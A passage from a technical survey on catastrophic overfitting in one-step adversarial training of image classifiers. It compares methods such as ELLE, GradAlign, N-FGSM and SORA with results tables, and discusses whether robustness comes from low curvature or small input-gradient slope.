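| ELLE-A | 44.32 | 18.03 | 12.25 | 21.04 | 2.87 |
| N-FGSM + ELLE-A | 45.05 | 20.48 | 12.03 | 21.26 | 4.37 |
| PGD-10 | 46.95 | 24.77 | 14.42 | 22.05 | 6.09 |

No run with either version of ELLE collapsed on these datasets or on SVHN, whereas GradAlign and N-FGSM both had failures on CIFAR-100. But a model can avoid collapse and still not be usefully robust. On CIFAR-10 at 26/255, ELLE-A scores only about two points above the 10% that a model would get by always giving the same answer. N-FGSM without the penalty beat both versions of ELLE at every CIFAR-10 radius up to 18/255. The penalty seems most useful as a safeguard added to N-FGSM. On SVHN at 12/255, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised accuracy from 21.2% to 26.4%.

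GradAlign's poor results at large radii are partly a tuning problem. Of the seven weights tried at a radius of 26/255 on CIFAR-10, from 0.25 to 16, only a weight of 1 avoided both collapse and a network that gives every image the same label. GradAlign's measure of misalignment rose to 1 for these constant networks, even though they are perfectly linear, because their gradients are almost zero and the gradient directions are essentially noise. ELLE's gap correctly went to zero for the same networks.

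The gap between the methods widened with longer training. Over 200 epochs, N-FGSM collapsed at radii of 8/255 and above on SVHN and 18/255 and above on CIFAR-10, while ELLE did not collapse at any radius. The group also trained a larger WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and measured accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Radius | N-FGSM | ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.86% | 39.41% |
| 16/255 | 13.75% | 18.82% |
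| 26/255 | 0.00% | 14.25% |

In 1,000-epoch runs at 18/255, 22/255 and 26/255, N-FGSM repeatedly lost and regained its robustness within a few epochs, while ELLE's robustness declined gradually because of ordinary overfitting. GradAlign with its default weights collapsed at 8/255 and 16/255 in 200-epoch runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen no collapse in their own 200-epoch runs, which used a different schedule.

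The gains on ImageNet were small. At 8/255, a ResNet-50 reached 12.4% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ELLE-A, 13.3% with N-FGSM and 14.6% with both. At 2/255, ELLE-A was slightly worse than plain FGSM, which had not collapsed.

ELLE's penalty cannot replace the attack during training. A model trained on SVHN at 12/255 with the penalty but no FGSM examples reached 5.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 32.2% for full ELLE. This was a single run, but the gap is very large. Random points can reveal that the loss bends, but not which direction is harmful.

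*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) tested ELLE-A independently and found that it also prevented collapse in every setting there. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255 and above, ELLE-A did no better than certified training, which minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, but on CIFAR-100 it did much better.

### Linearizing at the attacked image

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* penalizes LLR's linearity error at the point that a one-step attack reaches, which avoids LLR's multi-step search. The attack starts from a random point and takes one step to increase the penalty plus a margin loss (the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score). The weight update then minimizes the cross-entropy on the attacked image plus the same penalty, optionally with "flooding", which stops the training loss from falling below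 a chosen level.

This requires an extra forward and backward pass at the unaltered image, compared with one-step training from a random start. The penalty still contains an input gradient, so as written it should also need double backpropagation. But the paper reports 1.5 minutes per epoch, compared with 1.3 for FGSM and 3.3 for GradAlign. The small increase over FGSM suggests that the code treats the gradient as a constant when it updates the weights.

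On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the full method reached 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.1% for GradAlign. Removing the linearity penalty lowered accuracy to 42.2%, while removing only flooding lowered it to 44.3%. The theoretical argument is weaker, because the proof that bounds the linearity error assumes that the higher-order part of the loss is negligible, which is what the penalty is meant to achieve.

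### Limiting how far the outputs move

In experiments with a simple network, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) found that high local linearity may be enough to prevent collapse but isn't necessary. Two other methods limit how much an attack can change the network's outputs.

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, introduced guided adversarial training (GAT). It minimizes

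L(x) + λ·‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖²

where p is the list of class probabilities. The attack first moves every pixel value up or down at random, by half the radius on CIFAR-10. It then takes one step that raises the cross-entropy plus the same squared distance, and clips the result. In alternate iterations, the attack leaves out the distance term, which makes the training examples more varied.

GAT is stricter than a linearity penalty. ELLE doesn't penalize a loss that rises in a straight line, but GAT also penalizes the slope, because the probabilities still change along that line. In this respect, GAT resembles TRADES with a one-step attack. A ResNet-18 trained with GAT had 47.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 43.1% for FGSM-RS and 48.8% for ten-step TRADES.

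The same group came to think that GAT restricts the outputs too uniformly. A year later, *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, by Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, introduced NuAT, which replaces the squared distance with a penalty on the whole batch. NuAT arranges the changes in the logits in a matrix, with one row per image and one column per class, and penalizes its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

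Suppose a batch has two images, and the attack changes one logit of each by 1. The nuclear norm of the changes is √2 ≈ 1.41 if the attack changes the same logit for both images and 2 if it changes a different logit for each, although the sum of squared changes is 2 in both cases. Maximizing the norm during the attack therefore pushes images toward a wider range of wrong classes. The training step then reduces the norm.

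Neither method differentiates an input gradient. Compared with one-step adversarial training from a random start, both add a forward pass on the unaltered image and an ordinary backward pass through it. NuAT also computes the singular values of a small matrix.

De Jorge and colleagues found that GAT and NuAT still collapsed at larger radii with their default training. NuAT's clean accuracy rose from 73.2% at 8/255 to 80.1% at 16/255, a typical sign of collapse. Adding either method's penalty to N-FGSM prevented this. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 0.5% accuracy under AutoAttack for GAT at 16/255, and 13.8% after adding ELLE-A. A likely reason is that GAT and NuAT compare outputs only at the unaltered image and at the point their own attack reaches. If the loss bends so that this point is harmless, the penalty is small. This is harder with ELLE because it uses random points.

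### A quadratic upper bound on the attacked loss

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, use curvature in a different way. They look at how cross-entropy bends as the logits change, rather than the pixels. That curvature has a simple formula and never exceeds ½ in any direction, whatever the network. If Δ is the change in the logits caused by a perturbation δ, it follows that

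L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + Δ·(p − y) + ¼‖Δ‖²

Here p is the list of class probabilities at the unaltered image, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The difference p − y is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, so computing it takes a subtraction instead of a backward pass.

For example, with two classes and logits of 2 for the correct one and 0 for the other, the loss is 0.13. If an attack moves both logits to 1, the loss rises to 0.69. The three terms of the bound are 0.13, 0.24 and 0.50, which total 0.87.

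In training, the attack stays the same and the bound replaces the loss on the attacked image. This adds a forward pass on the unaltered image and an ordinary backward pass through it. Because the bound overstates the loss, it can make training favor robustness too much and lower the network's clean accuracy. You and Lee therefore also tested a version that shifts linearly from the bound to the ordinary attacked loss during training.

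They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 100 epochs, with and without the bound. The table shows results for the version that uses the bound throughout.

| Training method | AutoAttack, alone | AutoAttack, with bound | Clean, alone | Clean, with bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 43.34% | 38.48% | 84.32% | 71.13% |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% | 81.21% | 80.76% |
| GradAlign | 45.75% | 47.33% | 82.93% | 79.75% |
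| ELLE-A | 43.52% | 45.51% | 82.14% | 77.60% |
| PGD-10 | 48.33% | 49.91% | 81.53% | 80.24% |

Apart from FGSM-RS, these methods gained 1.6 to 2.0 points in robust accuracy. ELLE-A also lost 4.5 points in clean accuracy, but the gradual version lost only 1.2 points and had the same robust accuracy. Training ELLE-A with the bound took 1.21 hours instead of 0.97. Two other one-step methods that already had close to 48% accuracy under AutoAttack gained practically nothing from the bound.

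Training with the bound also tended to reduce the curvature of the loss. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images, was generally smaller in networks trained this way. The effect is indirect, since the formula limits how far the logits move and doesn't measure how the loss bends between the two images.

The bound holds for the perturbation the attack found, which may not be the worst within the radius. You and Lee blame this for the failure with FGSM-RS, arguing that its weak attacks led the bound to smooth the loss in the wrong places. They did not test this explanation separately.

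## The case that changing the attack step is enough

GradAlign and ELLE keep the loss nearly linear so that a full-length gradient step lands on a harmful point. Another option is to change the step itself by adding noise to it or adjusting its length during training. If this prevents catastrophic overfitting equally well, one-step training needs no linearity penalty.

### N-FGSM: stronger noise and no clipping

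De Jorge and colleagues point out that the clipping in FGSM-RS can remove much of the gradient step. Suppose the random start raises a pixel value by 6/255 and the gradient step raises it by another 8/255. With a radius of 8/255, clipping cuts the total change from 14/255 to 8/255, so only 2/255 of the step remains, and stronger noise would leave even less.

Their method, N-FGSM, treats noise as data augmentation, like random cropping. The noisy image replaces the original, and the attack starts from there:

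x + η + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + η))

Each entry of η is a random number between −k and k. By default, k is 2ε and the step α is ε. Without clipping, a pixel value can change by up to 3ε, or 24/255 when ε is 8/255. If the gradient's signs are independent of the noise, the typical change is √(4/3 + 1) · ε ≈ 1.53ε, or about 12/255, compared with 7/255 for FGSM-RS.

De Jorge's group tested whether a longer step alone could explain the benefit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, lengthening the gradient step without adding noise gave zero robust accuracy. With noise of k = ε, a step of 1.25ε reached 49.7% under PGD-50-10, but a step of 1.5ε collapsed, so longer steps need stronger noise. Training older methods at a larger radius didn't work either. When FGSM-RS was trained at 12/255, its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 46.1% to zero. GradAlign gained 2.5 points of robust accuracy but lost 8.6 points of clean accuracy.

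In the original comparison, N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign under PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using about a third of the computation. Pan lists AutoAttack results from the FastAT Benchmark in which the two are also about equal on CIFAR-10, at 47.8% for N-FGSM and 48.0% for GradAlign.

N-FGSM was also easier to tune. With a PreActResNet-18, its default noise worked in every setting except SVHN at 12/255, whereas GradAlign needed a different weight for each radius. With a WideResNet-28-10, the group found no competitive weight for GradAlign on SVHN at 6/255 or above. But N-FGSM also needed new settings on this network, at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 10/255 and 12/255 on SVHN.

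On ImageNet at 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.1%, slightly above the 16.5% of FGSM-RS, while plain FGSM collapsed to 0.1%. At the same radius, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that FGSM-RS collapsed and plain FGSM did not. Whether FGSM or FGSM-RS collapses on ImageNet may depend on details of the training setup or on chance.

N-FGSM may still work by keeping the loss close to linear. De Jorge and colleagues suggest, based on its smooth loss surface, that strong noise implicitly regularizes the loss. They cite earlier theory that links training on noisy inputs to a smoothness penalty. If they are right, N-FGSM gets the effect of a penalty without computing one. However, it has no way to adjust if the loss becomes nonlinear anyway, and it did collapse in the 200-epoch runs of Abad Rocamora and colleagues.

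### Robust at some step lengths only

Teymourian and colleagues began their work on SORA, a training method with an adjustable step length, by testing collapsed networks with FGSM steps of different lengths. The table compares a network trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to one trained with SORA.

| Training and attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
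| FGSM-trained, under FGSM | 38.2% | 91.3% | 58.1% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| FGSM-trained, under PGD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| SORA-trained, under FGSM | 69.4% | 64.0% | 51.8% | 40.4% | 32.9% |
| SORA-trained, under PGD | 69.0% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 28.5% | 14.2% |

The SORA network becomes steadily less accurate as the attack gets larger. The collapsed network does badly at 3/255 but very well at 5/255. The group calls this epsilon overfitting. Every training attack has the same size and the directions vary little, so the network only has to lower its loss where those attacks land.

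The peak only loosely matches the training length, since the network trained at 8/255 did best at 5/255 among the lengths in the table. But training at a larger radius moved the peak toward longer steps, which supports the explanation.

The bent one-pixel loss has the same shape, with a harmful point partway along the step. A one-step attack could find that point by keeping the step's direction and changing only its length. For short steps, accuracy rose and fell smoothly with length, so the group modeled the loss along the step as a parabola.

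### An alignment measure from existing gradients

One-step training computes the input gradient g at the random starting point to create the attack. It then runs a backward pass on the attacked image to update the weights. Continuing this pass through one more layer, down to the pixels, gives a second input gradient, g′, with almost no extra computation. The group's alignment measure, PertAlign, is the cosine between g and g′.

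Unlike GradAlign's cosine, PertAlign is only a monitoring tool and not part of the training loss, so it needs no double backpropagation.

For a short step of size α in direction v, a Taylor expansion gives

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

Here Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along v, and (Hv)⊥ is the part perpendicular to g. The part parallel to g changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so it does not affect the cosine. If the input were a single pixel, PertAlign would stay at 1 until the gradient changed sign.

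In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775. Accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged about 50 batches later, roughly an eighth of an epoch. Teymourian and colleagues claim that PertAlign gives earlier warning than other measures, but in their appendix GradAlign's cosine and ELLE's linearity gap start to change at about the same time. PertAlign's real advantage is that it takes almost no extra computation.

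### Choosing the step length

SORA's step-size rule uses the same two gradients but a different ratio. Let p be the sign of g, the direction of the FGSM step. The slope along p is p·g = ‖g‖₁ at the start, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes, and p·g′ at the attacked image. Their ratio,

r = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁,

is the fraction of the slope that remains after the step. On a parabola, the slope changes at a constant rate, so a downward-bending loss peaks at a distance of

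α* = α / (1 − r)

If half the slope remains after a step of 8/255, the peak is at 16/255. If the slope is the same size but has the opposite sign, r is −1 and the peak is at 4/255. The sine-shaped one-pixel loss is an example of the second case. Its slope is 1.26 at the center and −1.26 at t = 1, so the formula gives t = 0.5, which is where the loss peaks. If r is 1 or more, the loss doesn't bend downward, and SORA uses the longest step it allows.

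In practice, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the result at 2ε. It also uses a moving average of r in which each new batch has a weight of 5%. With a constant numerator, the formula no longer estimates where the peak is, but it still shortens the step when the slope falls. If the constant is on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, SORA at a radius of 8/255 takes the maximum step of 16/255 as long as at least 68% of the slope remains.

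SORA then draws a separate step for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and α*. The average step is therefore ε when α* is at its cap. Like N-FGSM, SORA doesn't clip the result to the radius.

The ratio r becomes available only during the weight update, too late to change the attack that produced it. SORA therefore uses r to adjust the attack on the next batch, which avoids attacking the same images twice. Teymourian and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the weights change little between batches, all batches come from the same data, and collapse affects all images at once.

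Pan provides evidence against the last of these reasons. Among the validation images that were robust before a collapse, 16% lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. These images tended to have smaller margins between the correct class and the others. A batch average could be late to show a problem that begins with a minority of images.

On CIFAR-10, SORA kept α* at the cap except in a few early batches, which makes it very similar to N-FGSM. A random step between 0 and 2ε is the same as a fixed step of ε plus noise between −ε and ε. SORA's random starting point adds up to another ε of noise in either direction, so the total noise can reach 2ε, the default limit for N-FGSM. The two methods also have almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack, 43.8% for SORA and 44.0% for N-FGSM.

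### Results beyond CIFAR-10

The methods differ much more on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, where SORA adjusted its step length throughout training. The table gives averages over three seeds for a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% |
| GradAlign | 45.71% | 0.77% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% |
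| ELLE | 79.80% | 34.60% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| PGD-2 | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| PGD-10 | 77.62% | 50.70% |

N-FGSM fails here with its default noise. But ELLE, which uses a linearity penalty, is less than a point behind SORA in robust accuracy, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. With a different network, SENet-18, ELLE is ahead by 39.9% to 34.8%. SORA's clearer advantages over ELLE are higher clean accuracy with PreActResNet-18 and less computation. Two-step PGD training beats SORA by more than five points in robust accuracy.

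On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA had 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM. SORA's clean accuracy was also higher, at 57.26% compared with 49.38%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the three-point gap in robust accuracy is weaker evidence than the PathMNIST result. N-FGSM did better on Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet-28-10, where it had 16.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 14.3% for SORA.

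The PathMNIST comparison also favors SORA somewhat, because the group used this dataset to choose SORA's settings. Raising the constant in the step formula from 0.02 to 0.05 cut SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 19.9%. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.8% to 37.1% on PathMNIST, but lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10. GradAlign failed at all five weights the group tried, but the highest was 1, half of what Andriushchenko and Flammarion used at 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

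The group does show that one set of settings can give reasonable results on very different datasets. They consider this essential for a fast method, since repeated tuning could take more computation than multi-step training.

In an ablation on PathMNIST, the researchers removed or changed one part of SORA at a time.

| Version of SORA | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.69% | 45.56% |
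| No random step for each pixel value | 85.67% | 45.35% |
| Clamped step size | 86.82% | 34.08% |
| No adaptive step length | 89.93% | 17.23% |

They conclude that the attack's strength and the variety of its directions both matter. However, the ablation supports the adaptive step length much more than the variety, since removing the random steps made almost no difference.

SORA still relies on the geometry of the loss. For a quadratic loss, r equals 1 + α·pᵀHp/‖g‖₁, so it measures curvature along the attack direction relative to the slope. SORA uses this measurement to aim the attack, while GradAlign and ELLE use it to change the loss directly. Teymourian and colleagues argue that adjusting the attack constrains the network less and so preserves more clean accuracy. Their results cast doubt on the need for a penalty, but not on the role of curvature in collapse.

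### Can the data cause collapse?

Other researchers have looked for what causes the loss to curve in the first place. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute it to the data, since adding faint class patterns to the images was enough to make FGSM training collapse.

In this account, lost linearity is an intermediate step, because a nonlinear loss lets the network use the patterns without being vulnerable to FGSM. A linearity penalty would then work by preventing the network from doing this, even though the incentive comes from the data.

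The data might also explain why N-FGSM works on CIFAR-10 and fails on PathMNIST with the same network, radius and default settings. Teymourian and colleagues point to the tissue images' finer textures, smaller differences between classes and uneven class sizes. They did not vary these properties separately, so it isn't clear which matter.

### Collapse as a planted trigger

Zhao and colleagues compare collapsed networks to backdoored ones and think a separate pathway in the network responds to the trigger in the FGSM perturbation. They tested this on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 by tracking the average attack direction for each class and penalizing attack directions that resembled it. FGSM-RS training ended with 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalty and 14.8% with it, and the network trained with the penalty did not collapse.

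They take this as confirmation that the triggers exist, but the experiment is hard to interpret. As written, the penalty depends only on the signs of the input gradient, so it should not affect training. The code presumably does something the formula omits. Their plots also show that the attack directions for different classes overlap almost completely after a collapse. They reply that the triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation.

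Collapsed networks had some convolutional weights far from the average for their layer, so the group's second intervention was a penalty that grows exponentially with this distance. With the penalty, FGSM-RS stayed stable in all three runs and reached 15.7% under AutoAttack. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights did not prevent collapse, and clipping the outlying weights helped only partly.

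This result is compatible with a loss of linearity. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network, the filter that misaligned the gradients also had unusually large weights, so a penalty on outlying weights might work by suppressing such filters. Zhao and colleagues treat gradient misalignment as a consequence of the separate pathway, but they did not measure whether their interventions restored linearity.

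The group also tried to repair collapsed networks by fine-tuning them on clean images for one epoch. This could make training stable again, but collapse tended to return, evidently because one-step training keeps recreating the problem.

In the same experiments, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at 16/255, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found it stable at that radius. The training setups differ, so the chosen penalty weight may have caused the collapse, but the result shows that adding GradAlign does not always prevent it.

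### Drift of the weights

Pan blames a drift in the weights that barely changes the training loss, so training does little to reverse it. Pan therefore reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images fell more than eight points below its best value.

Pan added resets to a one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10. None of the runs then collapsed, and average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 29.1% to 50.45%. Timing was important. In one run, a threshold of ten points instead of eight delayed the first reset by an epoch. By then the running average had also deteriorated, and final accuracy was only 7.9%. A reset at a fixed epoch, with no monitoring, saved the same run almost as well as the eight-point threshold.

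The method Pan fixed already penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, much as GAT and NuAT do, so this result doesn't show that training can do without a penalty. According to Pan, these penalties keep the running average of the weights robust, so training has a good set of weights to return to.

Resets did not fix plain FGSM training, which ended at 38.3% under AutoAttack, no better than using the running average alone. Pan explains that in this case the weights drift steadily in one direction and pull the average with them.

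That explanation weakens the broader claim that collapse is undirected drift. Pan measured the nearly flat training loss on plain FGSM runs, where the weights keep drifting in the same direction. Something is probably pushing them that way, even if the total change in the loss is small.

In Pan's account, lost linearity is a symptom of weight drift. It still appears before the loss of robustness, since the one-step attack has already diverged from PGD by the time robustness drops. Lost linearity can therefore be both a result of weight drift and the direct reason that the attack fails. To separate the two roles, researchers would have to let the weights drift while keeping the loss linear, and see whether the network stays robust.

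## Does robustness come from low curvature or from a small slope?

Keeping the loss linear makes a one-step attack accurate, but that alone doesn't make a network robust, because a linear loss can still be steep enough for a small perturbation to raise it sharply. A network might therefore resist attacks because its loss has a small slope, low curvature, or both. Results with the penalties described so far rarely separate these explanations, since most of them change slope and curvature together.

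### A straight loss that gives no protection

A linear classifier shows that gradient alignment alone is not enough for robustness. Its score is s = w·x, where a positive score means the correct class, and its loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ). The input gradient is −(1 − p)w, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. Changing the image changes p, which changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Gradient alignment is therefore 1 at any weight size, and the GradAlign penalty is zero.

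A linear classifier has no curvature, but it can still be fragile. If it has 3,072 weights of magnitude 0.01, an attack that changes each input value by up to 8/255 can shift the score by about 0.96. An image that the classifier gets right with a score of 0.9, or 71% confidence, then drops to −0.06 and changes label.

Shrinking all the weights doesn't help, because the scores shrink with them. With weights of 0.001, the same image has a score of 0.09 and the attacker shifts it by 0.096. Robustness depends on the slope relative to the margin, which is how far the score has to fall before the label changes. Making the classifier more robust therefore requires weights that give a larger score for the same total slope.

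This fits what Andriushchenko and Flammarion found when they trained a deep network with GradAlign but without FGSM examples. They report that robustness did not improve significantly, though they give no accuracy figure. They concluded that the penalty has to be used with some form of adversarial training.

### Why the linearity term in LLR works alone

LLR seems to contradict this. Qin and colleagues removed its slope term and trained only on the ordinary loss and γ, the largest linearity error within the perturbation radius. They used a WideResNet-28-8 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 and a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a radius of 4/255.

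| Dataset and penalty | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, γ alone | 84.75% | 50.42% | 49.38% |
| CIFAR-10, γ and slope | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |
| ImageNet, γ alone | 71.4% | 41.3% | not run |
| ImageNet, γ and slope | 72.7% | 47.0% | not run |

On CIFAR-10, penalizing γ alone worked about as well as adversarial training, which reached 48.79% under the multi-targeted attack with the same architecture and activation function. So penalizing γ can make a network robust without any attacked images in the loss, while another measure of linearity gives almost no robustness.

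Unlike gradient alignment, γ depends on the size of the gradient. In the linear classifier, the score is linear in the input but the logistic loss is not, and γ measures the loss's departure from linearity. For an image with a score of 1 and weights of 0.01, γ is about 0.10. Doubling all the weights raises the score to 2, lets the attacker shift it by 1.93, and raises γ to about 0.30. Gradient alignment is 1 in both cases.

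Penalizing γ therefore discourages steep scores, while the ordinary loss pushes the scores up. Together they favor a larger score for the same slope, which is what would make the linear classifier more robust.

Qin and colleagues prove a general version of this for cross-entropy. Their proof uses matrix algebra, but the idea can be expressed with an average and a variance. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the linear approximation of the logits by Δ₁, Δ₂, …. Let p₁, p₂, … be the class probabilities at the image, y the correct class, and m the average of the changes, weighted by these probabilities.

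1. The slope term is δ·∇L = m − Δ_y, the average change minus the change in the correct logit.
2. The bend in cross-entropy adds ½V to the loss, where V is the variance of the changes, the sum of pᵢ(Δᵢ − m)² over all classes.
3. The correct class alone contributes p_y(Δ_y − m)² to V, which is p_y times the square of the slope term. The slope term squared is therefore at most V/p_y.
4. If e is the error of this quadratic approximation of the loss, then ½V is at most γ + |e|.

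Combining the last two steps gives

|δ·∇L| ≤ √( 2(γ + |e|) / p_y )

If we ignore e, a γ of 0.1 limits the slope term to 0.5 for an image that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.8. The limit falls slowly because of the square root, so cutting γ to 0.01 still allows a slope term of 0.16. This may be why adding the explicit slope penalty helped, especially on ImageNet, where it raised robust accuracy by 5.7 points and cut the success rate of the forced-label attack from 1.9% to 0.4%.

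The error e is the weak point of the argument. The straight one-pixel loss 0.5 + 0.4t has γ = 0 and a slope of 0.4, so the bound can hold only if e is not negligible. A network could produce such a loss if its logits curved in a way that exactly cancelled the curvature of cross-entropy. The proposition doesn't rule this out, although the ablation suggests that training doesn't usually produce such a network.

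The result also depends on the choice of loss. Qin and colleagues note that no such bound exists for loss functions in general. If the loss were the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, a two-class network with linear logits would have a γ of zero however steep it was. With cross-entropy, penalizing γ partly penalizes slope, so the success of penalizing γ alone is poor evidence that straightness protects a network.

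### Early attempts to penalize only the slope

Penalties on the input gradient are older than adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun introduced double backpropagation in 1991 to train with such a penalty and improve accuracy on new data. Later groups tried the same penalty as a defense. Finlay and Oberman (2019) report in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* that the evidence was mixed and that the penalty had not been competitive with multi-step adversarial training. Researchers were also wary of the penalty because of the risk of gradient masking.

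Finlay and Oberman first worked out when a small slope is enough. Let the margin be the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for a wrong class, and let ω be the most by which a perturbation within the radius can lower the margin beyond its linear prediction. An attacker who changes each pixel value by at most ε can't change the label if

ε · ‖slope of the margin‖₁ + ω ≤ margin

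where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. With a margin of 0.5, an ω of 0.1 and a radius of 8/255, the slopes may add up to at most 12.75, or about 0.004 per pixel value on CIFAR-10. A robust network thus needs a large margin, a small slope and a small linearity error. A defense that only rescales the outputs shrinks the slope and the margin together and gains nothing.

Finlay and Oberman's penalty avoids double backpropagation. It takes a short step along the sign of the gradient, divides the change in loss by the length of the step, and squares the result. The weight update treats the direction as fixed. They suggest that this version also discourages nonlinearity, because the change in loss includes the linearity error over the step. But their step has a length of 0.01, which on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel value by about a twentieth of a brightness level. That is far too short to measure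 how the loss curves over 8/255. They report that ω still fell substantially during training, so the smaller slope probably reduced the nonlinearity.

They trained a ResNeXt-34 with ReLUs on CIFAR-10. They then ran four attacks, one of them gradient-free, on 1,000 images and kept the best result for each image.

| Training | Clean | At 2/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope penalty, weak | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
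| Slope penalty, strong | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |

The penalty clearly works, since an undefended network had only 1.1% accuracy at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about five points better. That description fits the network adversarially trained at 2/255, which beats the strong penalty in all three columns. The network adversarially trained at 8/255 beats the strong penalty by almost 13 points at 8/255, though with much lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet, a slope penalty designed for attacks of limited Euclidean length gave almost no protection at 8/255, where the correct label was among the network's top five guesses for only 4.1% of the attacked images.

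### A slope penalty that nearly matches adversarial training

The case for slope became much stronger with Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier built from attention layers, on ImageNet with the objective

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

with a radius ε of 4/255. (They also divide by 0.225 because the network receives rescaled pixel values.) The second term is the rise in loss that an FGSM step would cause if the loss were perfectly straight. The objective thus resembles adversarial training with the attack replaced by its linear prediction, and the network sees only unaltered images.

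| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slope penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the penalty reaches 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy, with slightly better clean accuracy. Raising its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 brought robust accuracy to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the robustness, because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients.

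Earlier slope penalties had done much worse, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the difference mainly to the activation function. Swin uses GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. To isolate the activation function's effect, they replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, another smooth function, and trained each version with both methods.

| Activation | Slope penalty, clean | Slope penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
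|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 33.4% |

Smooth activations add at least 23 points with the slope penalty but less than two with adversarial training. The proposed explanation is that a ReLU network's gradient jumps at the borders between linear regions, so gradient descent on a penalty containing that gradient is not guaranteed to work. The ReLU network's clean accuracy supports this, because it shows that the network failed to learn the task. If the penalty had merely hidden the gradients, the network would have kept its clean accuracy and looked robust to weak attacks.

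The method also needed both an adaptive optimizer, such as Adam, and a very small initial learning rate, because the gradient's size changes drastically at the start of training. Without them, performance crashed even in smooth networks. All the networks started from ordinary pretrained weights.

This does not settle the question in favor of slope. The penalty acts only on the slope at the image, yet the network resists attacks at a distance of 4/255, so its loss can't bend upward sharply on most images. Either the slope penalty also limited the curvature, or smooth activations already kept it low. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not measure curvature, but there is a hint in their results that some remained. The gap to adversarial training is 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. It more than doubles each time the radius doubles, as one would expect if curvature matters more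 farther from the image. However, they point out that adversarial training at a smaller radius might have widened the gap at that radius.

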